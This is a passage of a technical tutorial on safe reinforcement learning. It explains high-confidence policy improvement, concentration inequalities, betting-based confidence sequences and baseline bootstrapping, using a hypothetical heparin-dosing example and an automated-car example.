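# Safe reinforcement learning with statistical confidence guarantees in medicine and driving

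## What a confidence guarantee in reinforcement learning promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions. A program tries actions, or studies records of actions people have taken, and learns which choices lead to good results later. Most reinforcement learning algorithms don't guarantee that the behaviour they learn will be good. Bad decisions in a hospital or on a road can injure someone, so one line of research adds a statistical guarantee to the learning itself. The algorithm may replace the current decision rule only when the data support the change at a confidence level the user set in advance.

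A hypothetical hospital gives heparin, a drug that slows blood clotting, by continuous infusion. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause bleeding. Every six hours a nurse measures the clotting time, and a doctor raises, lowers or maintains the infusion rate. The hospital has records of 500 stays in which patients were treated this way, and wants to know whether a computer could use them to find a better dosing rule.

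The *state* is the description of the patient at the moment of decision: the latest clotting time, body weight, whether there was a recent operation. The *action* is the doctor's choice (raise, hold or lower). The *reward* is a number that scores what follows, here 1 if the next clotting time falls in the target range and 0 if it does not. One whole stay, written out as an ordered list of states, actions and rewards, is a *trajectory*. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, often rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

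R(τ) = (Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ − R₋) / (R₊ − R₋)

Here τ is the trajectory, rₜ is the reward at step t, and R₋ and R₊ are lower and upper limits on the sum. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, a patient who spends nine of twelve intervals in range has a return of 9/12, or 0.75.

A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Doctors' habits are also a policy. If doctors raise the rate in 70 out of 100 cases with a certain low clotting time and hold it in the other 30, their policy in that state is 0.7 for "raise" and 0.3 for "hold". The performance of a policy, ρ(π), is its expected return, which is the average return over all the stays it could produce.

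The *behaviour policy* produced the recorded data. The *evaluation policy* is the new rule whose performance the hospital wants to judge from those data. The *baseline policy* is the one in use today, which a new rule must match or beat. The behaviour and baseline policies are often the same, but they differ if, say, the hospital adopted a new protocol last year and most of its records are older.

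### The definition of a safe algorithm

The guarantee in its standard form comes from Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The user picks a performance level ρ₋ and a probability of error δ. The algorithm receives the data set D and returns either a new policy or the answer No Solution Found, in which case the old policy stays. The algorithm is *safe* if

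Pr(it returns a policy π with ρ(π) < ρ₋) ≤ δ.

If the hospital sets ρ₋ to the performance of its present dosing and δ to 0.05, the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning a dosing rule that is worse on average. *Lecture 15* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning (Brunskill, 2019) states the same guarantee as a probability of at least 1 − δ that the algorithm will not replace the current policy with a worse one. Returning No Solution Found leaves the current policy in place, so it never counts as an error.

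The 2015 definition also requires the guarantee to hold no matter how the user tunes the algorithm's settings. The algorithm may assume only that the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a process, the next state depends only on the present state and action, the rules stay fixed over time, and the decision-maker may see only part of the state.

Guaranteeing that a new policy is no worse than the current one is a modest promise by the standards of learning theory. Older methods, called probably approximately correct, guarantee with probability 1 − δ that the policy comes within a small distance of the best possible one after a bounded number of steps, but the bounds are enormous. Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), cites one such algorithm that needs about 10¹⁷ time steps on a small grid puzzle, while his own methods reach a high-confidence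 improvement on a similar puzzle after about 10³. Most of that difference arises because the weaker guarantee is much easier to establish.

### Where the probability lies

In the definition, δ = 0.05 is a probability over the random data set D, not a statement about patients or the new policy. Different patients might have arrived, or the same doctors might have chosen differently, and the algorithm would then have returned a different result.

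The guarantee means that if a thousand copies of the hospital each ran the same algorithm with δ = 0.05 on their own 500 stays, drawn from the same population under the same behaviour policy, on average no more than 50 would end up with a policy below ρ₋. According to a University of Massachusetts tutorial, this probability statement applies to the algorithm, not to any particular solution it returns.

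A 95% lower confidence bound on a policy's performance is a number that a procedure computes from data and that exceeds the true performance with probability at most 5%. Thomas describes an executive who asks a researcher for such a bound on a new policy, and the researcher computes 0.8. The researcher may report that 0.8 is a 95% lower confidence bound. It would be wrong to report that the policy performs at 0.8 or better with probability 0.95, because nothing random remains once the data are collected, and the true performance is a fixed number that either reaches 0.8 or does not. People misread other confidence intervals in the same way.

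When a safe algorithm returns a new policy, the definition alone does not let the hospital be 95% confident that the policy is good. Assuming that it does is a second misreading, less familiar than the first and probably more important in practice. In Thomas's counter-example, an algorithm returns No Solution Found with probability 1 − δ whatever the data contain, and the user has set ρ₋ higher than any policy can reach. Every policy this algorithm returns is bad, yet it meets the definition because it returns a policy so rarely. Among the thousand hospitals, 950 keep their old dosing and 50 get a new rule, and all 50 rules fall short of ρ₋.

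The example is contrived, but milder versions are easy to imagine. If the data are so thin that only 80 of the thousand hospitals get a new rule, the guarantee permits 50 of those 80 to be worse than the baseline. If 900 get one, at most 50 of the 900 can be worse, which is under 6%. So a hospital that has just received a new policy learns little from δ unless it also has some idea of how often the algorithm returns a policy. An algorithm that always answers No Solution Found is safe but useless. Thomas therefore aims both to keep the guarantee and to return good policies frequently. On mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered simulated car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, his safe algorithms returned a policy in every trial once they had 5,000 trajectories.

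### The average, the action and the patient

Everything so far concerns ρ(π), the average return of a whole policy. A clinician may have a narrower question, such as whether to raise the dose for a patient in this condition, or whether this patient will come to harm. Guarantees can address these questions too, but they must be different from guarantees about ρ(π).

Suppose that the new heparin policy differs from the doctors' policy only in the first decision of each stay: the doctors hold the starting rate, and the new policy raises it. Suppose also that the true average returns, which nobody in the hospital knows, are these:

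| Patients | Share of stays | Doctors' policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recent operation | 90% | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Recent operation | 10% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.752 |

The new policy beats the baseline by 0.052, so an algorithm that returns it has made no error, and more data would only strengthen the evidence for it. Yet for the one patient in ten who is fresh from surgery, the policy's first action, raising the rate, is a mistake. The *value of an action in a state* is the expected return after taking that action there and following the policy from then on. For these patients, "raise" has a value of 0.50 and "hold" a value of 0.70. A lower bound on the average return over all stays can hold despite such mistakes, provided that gains elsewhere outweigh the losses. A bound on the value of the action itself would reveal the mistake, but only about 50 of the 500 stays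 involve these patients, and if the doctors nearly always held the rate for them, hardly any of the 50 show what raising it does.

Neither δ nor ρ₋ limits the fraction of individual trajectories that go badly. In the table, the average return for patients without a recent operation rises from 0.70 to 0.78. Suppose each of these patients has a return of 0.70 under the doctors' policy. Under the new policy, 39 out of 40 have a return of 0.80, while the fortieth bleeds in the first hours, comes off the infusion and scores 0. The average is still 0.78. The new policy is better on average, both overall and for this group, but one in 40 of these patients has a bleed that the old dosing would have avoided. Brunskill lists performance on a single trajectory among the questions studied in other lines of research.

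The reward is part of the problem, because a dangerous bleed scored no lower than a run of clotting times slightly out of range. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), let the user define harm separately from the return. Their general guarantee is Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where a(D) is the policy that algorithm a returns on data D, and g is positive exactly when that policy behaves in the way the user wants to rule out. In their example, the policy sets insulin doses before meals and the harm is low blood sugar. For heparin, the hospital could let g be the probability of a serious bleed under the new policy minus the probability under the old one. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm would have at most a 5% chance of returning a policy that makes bleeds more common, however much that policy improved clotting times.

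This fixes the problem in the example, since one bleed in 40 is more than none. But g is still an average over stays, so a bound on g limits how many patients bleed without guaranteeing that any particular patient won't.

### Other meanings of safety

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects several different definitions of "safe" that researchers use. Under one, a system is safe if it never reaches a state that people have labelled unsafe. Under another, it must always be able to return to any state it has visited, so that its errors are reversible.

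They treat constrained reinforcement learning as the usual formulation. Each step incurs a cost as well as a reward, and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays below a bound b. In the hospital, the cost might be 1 for each serious bleed. Some variants instead require the summed cost of a trajectory to stay below b with probability at least η. Here η refers to the share of hospital stays whose summed cost stays below b under a given policy, whereas 1 − δ refers to the share of possible data sets on which the algorithm avoids a bad answer.

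A constraint of this kind applies to a policy's true expected cost, but the algorithm has only an estimate of that cost. Many constrained methods offer no stated confidence, for the amount of data available, that a policy whose estimated cost meets the bound also meets it in reality. The user also can't restrict the search to acceptable policies, because that would require knowing each policy's true cost in advance.

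A common workaround is to subtract a penalty of λ times the cost from the objective. The user has to choose λ, and the right value depends on the problem. The supplement to the 2019 paper by Thomas and colleagues works through a case in which a program predicts job applicants' ability and should not favour one group. The penalty kept the average bias below 0.1 only when λ was about 4.9 or higher, and finding that figure took far more data than a user would normally have. Even a large λ can fail on a small data set. A dosing rule that causes bleeds may show none in 50 records, and the penalty is then zero whatever the value of λ. The 2019 framework lets a designer combine a cost bound with a confidence guarantee by putting the bound into g and requiring confidence 1 − δ.

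Formal verification proves that no run permitted by a mathematical model of the system can break a stated rule, such as entering a forbidden region. Where such a proof is available, it covers every trajectory, which a bound on average return cannot do, but it depends on having such a model. Control theory offers comparable guarantees and typically assumes that equations describe how the system moves from state to state, either exactly or with a known maximum error. Thomas assumes almost nothing about those transitions and regards this as both a benefit and a hindrance. His methods apply where people are part of the system and are hard to model, but where a good model exists, methods that use it may need less data. A car's motion can be modelled fairly well, but a patient's response to heparin is harder to model.

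### Safe and semi-safe algorithms

An algorithm needs a statistical tool to compute a lower bound on ρ(π) from a sample of returns. A concentration inequality is a theorem that limits the probability that a sample average lies far from its expected value. It requires no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution, but the bounds it yields are often very loose. Student's t-test usually gives tighter bounds by treating the sample average as normally distributed. This is nearly true for large samples, but for a finite sample it is exactly true only if the data come from a normal distribution. The bootstrap resamples the observed data many times and uses the spread of the resulting averages, so it relies on the sample resembling the population.

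Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *semi-safe* if it would be safe except that it relies on a reasonable but false assumption of this sort. The 2019 paper uses the terms *Seldonian* and *quasi-Seldonian* for this distinction, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*.

In the 2015 paper, the researchers tested how much the false assumption matters. They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 numbers from a skewed distribution with a long upper tail, like the one that tends to result when an algorithm reweights old data to judge a new policy. They computed a 95% lower bound on the mean and counted how often it exceeded the true mean over 100,000 trials. The concentration inequality never erred, which shows how conservative it is. The t-test's error rate was below the allowed 5% on small samples and approached 5% on large ones, while the bootstrap's stayed around 5% throughout. Thomas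 repeated the test in his thesis with a million trials and samples as small as five, and reports that the bootstrap erred slightly more than the 5% allowed. These results cover only one distribution, and the t-test or the bootstrap may do worse on others.

The bootstrap needs less data than the concentration inequality. On mountain car, the version with the concentration inequality never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories, and it needed 900 to produce an improvement. Versions with the bootstrap produced one with as few as 50. The UMass tutorial teaches readers to build a quasi-Seldonian algorithm first, largely for this reason.

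A less obvious argument for semi-safe algorithms is that even fully safe ones assume the process behind the data stays the same. In medicine, that may be a bolder assumption than the extra one semi-safe algorithms make. Thomas gives the example of a treatment for a bacterial infection. If the bacteria become resistant after the hospital has collected its records, the old data make the treatment look better than it now is. The heparin records also become outdated if the laboratory changes its clotting test or the ward starts to admit sicker patients. Whichever statistical tool produced the bound, it then describes the hospital's past conditions, not its current ones.

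## How concentration inequalities turn samples into bounds

If the ward, the laboratory and the patients do stay the same, the hospital can compute a lower confidence bound from its records. The simplest case is the doctors' own policy, because the 500 stays are direct samples of it. To judge a new policy from the same records, the hospital first multiplies each return by an *importance weight*, the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the doctors' policy. It then applies the same inequalities.

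The samples are X₁, …, Xₙ, their average is X̄, and the true mean is μ. Each stay supplies one sample. Decisions within a stay affect one another, but this is not a problem as long as one stay doesn't affect the next. A lower bound on μ fails when X̄ is too far above μ, so the task is to limit the probability of that.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Wassily Hoeffding published the best-known concentration inequality in 1963. It needs only independent samples that lie between 0 and 1.

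The proof starts from Markov's inequality: if Z is never negative, then Pr(Z ≥ a) ≤ E[Z]/a. For example, no more than a tenth of patients can have bills at least ten times the average, or their bills alone would exceed the total. Applied to the sample average itself, this gives a weak bound. It works much better on an exponential, which magnifies large deviations. For any λ > 0, X̄ exceeds μ by t or more exactly when exp(λ Σᵢ(Xᵢ − μ)) ≥ exp(λnt), so

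Pr(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λnt) · E[exp(λ Σᵢ(Xᵢ − μ))].

Because the samples are independent, the expectation on the right splits into a product of n factors, one per sample. Hoeffding's lemma limits each factor:

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²/8).

The 8 comes from the largest possible variance of X. The logarithm of the left side, as a function of λ, has value and slope zero at λ = 0. Its second derivative at any λ is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution on [0, 1]. That variance is at most 1/4, the variance of a fair coin scored 0 or 1. Integrating this bound twice from 0 shows that the logarithm is at most λ²/8.

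Together these steps give Pr(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λnt + nλ²/8) for every positive λ. The right side is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the lower confidence bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ X̄ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For samples between 0 and b, the margin is b times as wide.

With 500 stays and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.055. If the doctors' stays average 0.70, the hospital has a 95% lower bound of 0.645. The new heparin policy from the earlier example has a true average of 0.752. If the hospital tried it on 500 patients and their average was also 0.752, the lower bound would be 0.697, just below the doctors' 0.70. It would take another 54 patients with the same average to raise it to 0.70. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples, but reducing δ a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005, widens the margin by only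 59%.

Independence fails if the ward adjusts its dosing in response to earlier patients' results. Azuma's inequality covers this case, provided that each sample has mean μ given everything that came before it. The running sum of Xᵢ − μ is then a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. Returns reweighted to represent one fixed policy can meet the condition on the mean even while the ward's own policy changes. The proof changes in only one step, which applies Hoeffding's lemma to the last sample given the earlier ones, then to the sample before it, and so on back to the first, instead of splitting the expectation into independent factors. The margin is the same as Hoeffding's. Textbooks often state Azuma's inequality for steps of at most c in either direction, and using that version here with c = 1 needlessly doubles the margin.

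### Bounds that use more of the sample

Hoeffding's proof allows for a variance of 1/4 whatever the data look like. Bennett's inequality uses the true variance σ² instead, and its margin is √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n). In practice nobody knows σ². Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced it with the sample variance V:

μ ≥ X̄ − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

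The proof combines two statements, each with an allowed error probability of δ/2. The first is Bennett's inequality, and the second is that the true standard deviation exceeds the sample standard deviation by at most √(2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)). Splitting δ between them changes ln(1/δ) to ln(2/δ), and allowing for error in the sample standard deviation raises the coefficient 1/3 to 7/3. The samples must be independent and have known limits, but they need not all come from the same distribution.

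With 1,000 samples between 0 and 1, a sample variance of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is about 0.039 and the empirical Bernstein margin is about 0.017. The two terms of the empirical Bernstein margin each contribute about half. If the hospital knew that the variance was 0.01, Bennett's inequality would give a margin of 0.009, so having to estimate the variance doubles the margin. At 1,000 samples, the empirical Bernstein margin is wider than Hoeffding's once the variance exceeds about 0.12. With 51 samples or fewer, it is wider whatever the variance, because its last term alone exceeds Hoeffding's whole margin. The 50 or so patients in the records with a recent operation fall in that range, and both margins exceed 0.17 for them.

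Anderson's 1969 bound uses the whole sample. It rests on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which compares the fraction of samples at or below each value x with the true probability of a result at or below x. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) at every x at once. Of all the distributions within this margin, the one with the lowest mean sets the highest fraction ε of the samples to the lowest possible value, here 0. Its mean is the lower bound. With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.043, so the bound is the average after roughly the 43 highest samples are replaced with zeros.

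This calculation does not use the largest possible value, which matters a great deal for reweighted returns. An action has a large weight if the doctors rarely took it and the new policy often takes it, and the weights multiply over a long trajectory. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) computed 95% lower bounds from 100,000 trajectories of mountain car. The reweighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible one was above a billion. Hoeffding's bound was −5,831,000, empirical Bernstein's was −129,703 and Anderson's was 0.055. True performance lies between 0 and 1, so only Anderson's bound was informative. Truncated versions of the empirical Bernstein bound, covered later with off-policy evaluation, do better on such data. Anderson's bound also requires identically distributed samples, which rules out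 records from several behaviour policies. Thomas and colleagues add that it tends to be looser than empirical Bernstein when the data have no long tail.

### Certifying a rare failure

Suppose a developer wants to show that an automated car fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 drives, and has seen no failures so far. Each drive scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the developer needs an upper bound on the mean score. The same inequalities give this bound when their signs are reversed.

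Pass/fail data do not require a general inequality. If the drives are independent and share a failure probability p, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, whose probabilities can be computed exactly. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of seeing at most the observed number of failures is δ. With no failures in n drives, the bound solves (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. For δ = 0.05 the solution is close to 3/n, so about 3,000 drives without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001. With one failure, about 4,700 drives are needed.

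| Bound | What the samples must satisfy | What the margin depends on | Failure-free drives needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | independent, 0 or 1, same probability | number of failures | 3,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | independent, known limits | range and sample variance | 8,600 |
| Hoeffding | independent, known limits | range only | 1.5 million |
| Azuma | same mean given the past, known limits | range only | 1.5 million |
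| Anderson | independent, identically distributed, one known limit | whole sample | 1.8 million |

The gap is so large because an outcome that is either failure or success, with a small failure probability p, has a variance of about p, while Hoeffding's proof allows for a variance of 1/4 whatever p is. The Hoeffding margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so a margin of 1 in 1,000 takes on the order of a million samples. When the sample variance is zero, as it is when no failures are observed, the empirical Bernstein margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

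The choice of bound can decide whether a test programme is feasible, and it also matters for smaller samples. If a hospital tried a new dosing rule on 500 patients and none had a serious bleed, the 95% upper bound on the bleeding rate would be 0.6% with Clopper–Pearson, 1.7% with empirical Bernstein and 5.5% with Hoeffding. Of the three, only Hoeffding's bound would not rule out a rate of 2.5%.

### Many policies and many looks

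These bounds each apply to one policy, chosen without looking at the data. Suppose instead that the hospital computes a 95% lower bound for each of 20 dosing rules and adopts the rule with the highest bound. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 bounds was too high could be as much as 64%, and a rule whose bound is too high is more likely to be adopted.

By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are related. If the hospital computes each of m bounds with error probability δ/m, then all m hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. In Hoeffding's margin, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(m/δ). With 1,000 samples, the margin grows from 0.039 for one rule to 0.055 for 20 rules and 0.070 for 1,000. Maurer and Pontil give the corresponding bound with the sample variance, which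 has a narrower margin for rules whose returns vary less. The union bound can't be applied directly to an infinite family of policies, so they replace m with a measure of how varied the family's results can be on a finite sample, which makes the constants larger.

Checking a bound repeatedly as data accumulate causes a similar problem. The hospital might recompute its bound every month and switch policies as soon as the bound passes 0.70. Hoeffding's inequality assumes a sample size fixed in advance, but here the sample size depends on the results. If a bound errs exactly 5% of the time at any single check, and the averages are close to normally distributed, a second check after the sample has doubled raises the chance of at least one error to about 8%. If the hospital never stops checking, an error is certain eventually, because the sample average will at some point differ from the true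 mean by more than any fixed multiple of 1/√n.

The hospital could use the union bound to divide δ among its looks at the data. This is valid but makes the bounds looser than necessary, because successive looks share nearly all their data and tend to be wrong together.

### Confidence sequences and betting

A *confidence sequence* solves the problem of repeated looks directly. It is a series of bounds L₁, L₂, …, one for each sample size, that satisfies

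Pr(Lₙ ≤ μ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

A confidence sequence stays valid even if the user checks it after every sample and stops for any reason. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs confidence sequences from an imaginary gambling game.

Pick a candidate value m for the mean. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the true mean is higher. Before each sample she chooses a stake λᵢ between 0 and 1/m, using only the samples she has already seen. Her wealth after t samples is

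Kₜ(m) = Πᵢ (1 + λᵢ(Xᵢ − m)), for i = 1, …, t.

The limit on the stake keeps her wealth from going below zero. If the true mean is m, each factor has an expected value of 1, so the game is fair and her wealth is a martingale. By *Ville's inequality* (1939), a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The argument is similar to the one for Markov's inequality. Suppose the gambler leaves as soon as she has 20. Because the game is fair, her expected wealth on leaving is no more than the 1 she started with, so her probability of reaching 20 is at most 1/20.

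The statistician runs this game for every m at once and discards each m for which the gambler's wealth has reached 1/δ. The smallest remaining m is the lower bound. The bound is wrong only if the gambler's wealth reached 1/δ in the game where m equals μ, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of this ever happening to δ.

In the car example, each clean drive now scores 1. To show that more than 999 drives in 1,000 are clean, the gambler must win against m = 0.999. If she stakes everything each time (λ = 1/m), every clean drive multiplies her wealth by 1/0.999. She reaches 20 after 2,995 clean drives, the same number that the exact binomial bound requires, but one failure permanently wipes out her wealth. If she stakes half, she needs about 6,000 clean drives, and a failure only halves her wealth. The size of the bets therefore determines how fast the bound tightens, but any betting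 rule that uses only past data gives a valid bound.

Hoeffding's inequality comes from a version of this game in which each factor is exp(λ(Xᵢ − m) − λ²/8). By Hoeffding's lemma, the factor's expected value is at most 1 when m is the true mean. It is usually less than 1, so the gambler tends to lose money even then. Markov's inequality at a fixed n gives the ordinary Hoeffding bound, and Ville's inequality gives a bound that holds for all n at once with the same λ. If the hospital sets λ for 1,000 stays, it can also check the results at 500 and the margin at 1,000 is still 0.039. The margin at 500 is 0.058, compared with 0.055 if λ had been set for 500 stays. With λ fixed, however, the margin never falls below λ/8, about 0.019, no matter how many stays are added.

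Waudby-Smith and Ramdas therefore let the stake shrink as data accumulate and make it larger when past samples have varied little. Their default is

λₜ = √(2 ln(2/δ) / (vₜ₋₁ · t · ln(t + 1))),

where vₜ₋₁ is the variance estimated from earlier samples, with a cap at one half or three quarters of the largest permitted stake. In their simulations the resulting intervals were much narrower than Hoeffding's or empirical Bernstein's, above all for data with low variance and a lopsided distribution. Computing them takes a numerical search over m, since there is no closed formula.

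Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) explain much of this advantage in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*. They show that on large samples, with suitable bets, the betting interval is at least as narrow as the one Bernstein's inequality gives when the true variance is known. They also derive a minimum width for any valid method, and the betting interval matches it to within a factor of two and a logarithmic term. For bounded samples, a better inequality therefore can't reduce the amount of data needed much further, so any large reduction has to come from the samples themselves, for instance from weights that vary less.

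### Betting on the value of a policy

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies confidence sequences to off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits, where each trajectory is a single decision, such as one dose for one patient. The bounds stay valid when the behaviour policy changes in response to earlier results.

Reweighted rewards can be enormous, as in the mountain car data. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses a bet that needs no upper limit on the rewards. For a candidate value ν, the gambler puts a fraction b of her wealth on the next reweighted reward Y and keeps the rest as cash, so her wealth changes by the factor 1 − b + bY/ν. This is the earlier game with λ = b/ν. At worst, Y is 0 and she loses her stake, while a huge Y can only make her richer. The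 method gives only lower bounds, because a gambler who bets that the mean is lower than ν could lose more than she owns on one huge reward.

Nobody knows the best b in advance, so Ryu and colleagues spread the starting wealth over every b between 0 and 1. The total is within a factor of √(π(n + 1)) of what the best fixed b would have earned. For 500 samples the factor is about 40, so at worst the wealth from the best fixed b must reach about 800 before the mixture's reaches 20. They then choose the policy with the highest lower bound. Their guarantee on the loss from choosing wrongly scales with the standard deviation of the reweighted rewards and requires no tuning. In their experiments, the method chose better policies than earlier methods did.

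Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, considers an analyst who watches data arrive from a behaviour policy that someone else controls. The analyst keeps a confidence sequence for each of m candidate policies, with error probability δ/m each, and drops a candidate once its upper bound falls below another's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, this never eliminates the best policy. The number of samples needed to single out the best policy grows with (ln m + ln ln(1/Δ))/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the best policy and the runner-up. This number grows only logarithmically with m, but halving the gap roughly quadruples it. A model that predicts rewards can narrow the intervals, which remain valid even if the model is wrong. However, the intervals require the true probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its actions, and a hospital seldom has these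 for its doctors.

*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) certifies the average performance of a fixed robot policy from a small number of real runs, using a set of simulators to decide how much to bet before each run. The confidence interval shrinks quickly if the simulators are accurate and stays wide if they are not, but it keeps its coverage either way because all the samples come from real runs. Its examples so far are all synthetic. *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies betting to quantiles of the return instead of its mean.

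Most of these results concern single decisions or direct runs of the policy. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) extends betting bounds to many-step tasks and to an unlimited series of new policies. The method reweights the costs recorded under the current policy to compute an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost, which can be checked after every batch of data. In the simplest version, test k, counted from 0, has an error probability of δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)). With δ = 0.05, the first three tests get 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042. The error probabilities of the infinite series of tests add up to 0.05, so by the union bound the chance of ever approving an unsafe policy is at most 5%. The full method wastes less of this total by passing a successful test's share on to later tests.

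The range of the samples is still a weak point. To obtain a finite range, Tangri and Calliess cap the cumulative importance weights and assume that the true weights never exceed the cap. If some do, the estimated cost is too low, and the bound may lead us to accept a policy that should be rejected. Without capping, the weights average exactly 1 at every step, so they suggest checking whether the expected capped weight is below 1, which would show that the assumption has failed.

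## Bounding the value of a single action in a given state

Hoeffding's inequality can bound the value of a single action in a given state, as well as the value of a whole policy. For a single action, the samples are the outcomes of patients who received it in that state.

Suppose for now that each hospital stay involves only one decision. Among the 450 patients without a recent operation, the doctors held the heparin rate for 300, whose returns averaged 0.70, and raised it for 150, whose returns averaged 0.78. Either average could differ from the true mean by chance, so to justify a change, the hospital needs a lower bound on "raise" that exceeds an upper bound on "hold". With δ = 0.05 split equally between the two bounds, the lower bound on "raise" is 0.67 and the upper bound on "hold" is 0.78, so the doctors' choice stands. With the same two averages, the hospital would need about 1,150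 patients for each action to separate the bounds.

Comparing only two doses through separate intervals takes more patients than necessary. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the two averages would require about 470 patients on each dose. But 25 possible doses make 300 pairs, and one set of 25 intervals covers every comparison. Either way, the comparison is fair only if the state includes everything that influenced both the doctors' choice of dose and the outcome.

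### Many states at once

Now take a larger treatment problem with 750 patient states and 25 dose combinations, which makes 18,750 state–action pairs. If the hospital wants every interval to hold at once with probability 0.95, the union bound gives each pair an error probability of 0.05/18,750. With returns between 0 and 1, the two-sided Hoeffding margin for a pair with n visits is

√(ln(2 × 18,750 / 0.05) / (2n)) ≈ √(13.5 / (2n)).

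This is about 0.52 for a pair with 25 visits and 0.13 for a pair with 400.

A margin of 0.52 on each side makes an interval wider than the whole range of possible returns. Even if one action had a perfect return in all 25 of its visits and another scored 0 in all 25, their intervals would overlap, so no result could justify switching between them. Each action needs at least 28 visits before even this extreme difference justifies a switch. With 400 visits each, the averages must differ by more than 0.26. A difference of 0.08, as in the heparin example, justifies switching only after about 4,200 visits to each action.

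The union bound over all 18,750 pairs roughly doubles the margin, which would be 0.27 for a single pair with 25 visits. Dividing the data among so many pairs widens the intervals even more. An average of 25 visits per pair already takes nearly 470,000 recorded decisions, and doctors use a few familiar doses most of the time. A new policy can differ from theirs only by shifting towards actions they choose less often, and the rarest of these have the widest intervals.

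### Why later decisions matter

Real stays involve many decisions, and the return recorded after an action depends on what the doctors did next. Suppose raising the rate sends the clotting time too high in three patients out of ten. The doctors usually notice and lower the rate again, and these patients have an average return of 0.64. The other seven average 0.84, so the average after "raise" is 0.78.

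A new policy might raise the rate and then hold it whatever the next clotting time is. If the three patients who overshoot average a return of 0.30 under that policy, "raise" is worth only 0.68, less than the 0.70 for "hold". The recorded returns after "raise" don't show this drop because they all include the doctors' corrections. They can be used to estimate the value of "raise" only for a policy that changes this one decision and leaves the rest to the doctors. Returns from several visits to the same state within one stay also aren't independent, because they share later rewards.

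To value an action under a policy that nobody has followed, the hospital has to combine parts of different stays. The standard tool is the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, R is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and V(s′) is the value of that state under the new policy. The hospital estimates P by counting how often each next state followed each pair of state and action. It learns how often patients overshoot after "raise" from records of that action, and what happens after an overshoot from records of other patients whose doctors then held the rate.

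An interval for Q now depends on errors in the estimated model, and these errors accumulate. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) bounds the accumulated error. Suppose that, for every state-action pair, the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities sum to at most ε, and that the error in the rewards is similarly small. Then Q is off by at most 2εVₘₐₓ/(1 − γ), where Vₘₐₓ is the largest possible absolute return. With γ = 0.95 and Vₘₐₓ = 1, this bound is 40ε, so bounding Q to within 0.1 requires ε to be at most 0.0025.

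For a pair with N visits, their concentration inequality gives

ε = √((2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The factor 2^|S| is the number of possible sets of next states, and the inequality has to cover them all. With 750 states, 25 actions and 400 visits, ε is 1.63. The largest possible value is 2, for two distributions with no outcome in common. So 400 visits gave a usable margin of 0.13 in the one-step problem, but they tell the hospital almost nothing about where patients go next.

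### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues' answer is to leave most of these uncertain actions alone. Their algorithm, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), changes the baseline policy only where there are enough records. It works as follows:

1. Count the visits to each state–action pair.
2. Use the counts to estimate the transition probabilities and rewards.
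3. Choose a threshold N∧ and mark every pair with fewer visits as uncertain.
4. In each state, copy the baseline's probability for every uncertain action. Give all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among the others.
5. Recompute the values under this policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.
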